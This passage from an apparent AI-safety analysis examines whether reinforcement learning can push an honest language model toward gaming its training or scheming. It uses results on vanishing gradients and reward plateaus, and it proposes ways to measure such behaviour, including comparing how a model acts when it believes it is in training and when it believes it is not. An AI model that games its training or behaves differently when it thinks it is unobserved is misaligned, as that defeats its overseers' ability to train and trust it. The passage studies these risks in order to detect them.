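Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the problem is not specific to the one-parameter model. For a given prompt, let σ be the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the model might give. The size of the gradient is then at most

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer and γ measures how strongly the model's scores for the next token can respond to its weights. If nearly all the likely answers earn the same reward, σ is small and so is the gradient, even if a rare answer would earn far more. PPO has the same problem.

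In a simplified setting with linear models, they also prove that learning the right answer takes time of at least order 1/σ² with reinforcement learning, but only of order ln(1/σ) with supervised training. The one-parameter model fits this pattern because its σ² is p(1 − p), which makes 1/σ² about 22,000 at θ = −10.

To check that the difficulty wasn't just bad luck in sampling, Razin and colleagues trained three classifiers on tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, these labels did not include the one that would later earn reward. On those examples, the networks failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time with reinforcement learning, but learned the correct labels quickly with supervised training.

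They also tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the reward barely varied on many prompts, even though the model did badly on them. One was NarrativeQA, where the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question about it. Reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate or making the answers more random didn't help. With a supervised phase first, it reached 0.54.

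Adam enlarges small gradients, and it would get the one-parameter model across its plateau quickly if the gradient were exact. But Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient for a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still has little influence compared with the others.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues support the view that plateaus can block a change of strategy even where there is no barrier. They give attempts to reverse a model's existing behaviour as a typical case, and turning an honest model into a schemer would probably be such an attempt. However, their models were small by current standards, and they did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

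### If the pretrained model already behaves this way

A defender of the no-barrier argument can reply that a pretrained model is unlikely to start at θ = −10. It has learned from a huge range of text, and may already game its training often enough for reward to strengthen the habit. In the example, a model that games its training once in eight attempts needs only 11.3 time units. Reinforcement learning seems to have moved Qwen3-8B towards a way of reasoning it already had, and it could also strengthen unwanted behaviour that a model already has.

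An earlier training phase could also raise the frequency. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues used 1% of the supervised examples and 40% of the supervised steps, and still got 96% of the reward that the full supervised phase made possible. A few examples of a model gaming its training might have a similar effect if they were included in such a phase. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it common elsewhere.

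Training on other tasks might also move the model across the plateau. In the one-parameter model, if that training raised θ by 0.01 per time unit, θ would go from −10 to −2 in less than 800 units. But a push of 0.0001 in the other direction would outweigh the slope of the reward at −10, which is about 0.00005, and make gaming rarer still. On a plateau, the direction of training can depend more on these side effects of other tasks than on the reward.

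This reply is plausible, but it depends on numbers that someone would have to measure, starting with how often the starting model shows the behaviour on the prompts and sampling settings used in training. If ten answers to a prompt all look honest, the true rate of gaming on that prompt could still be 25%, while finding no gaming in 1,000 answers would put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Razin and colleagues estimated the variation in reward from ten answers per prompt, which is enough to identify prompts where most answers earn the same reward, but would nearly always miss a behaviour that occurs once in thousands of attempts.

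The difference in reward between answers with and without the behaviour matters just as much. In the example, gaming earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If honest answers earned 0.99, the slope would be a hundred times smaller, and even the climb from θ = −2 would take 1,125 time units. A capable honest model may already earn nearly all the available reward, in which case a schemer would earn almost no extra reward for the policy gradient to reinforce. Researchers could estimate the difference by sampling answers to the same prompts and comparing the average reward of those that show the behaviour with that of those that don't.

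Repeating both measurements at several points during reinforcement learning would show whether the behaviour spreads at the rate expected from its frequency and reward advantage. If it spread much faster, training on other prompts would be a likely cause.

All of this is easier for gaming than for scheming, because gaming shows in the answers while scheming depends on the motive. A model may game its training just to get immediate reward, and a schemer may give the same answers as an honest model. To measure how often a model schemes, researchers would need to distinguish these motives, for example by comparing how the model behaves when it believes it is in training and when it believes it is not. If a schemer and an honest model earn the same reward in training, σ can be zero even when half of the answers come from scheming, and the policy gradient favours neither.
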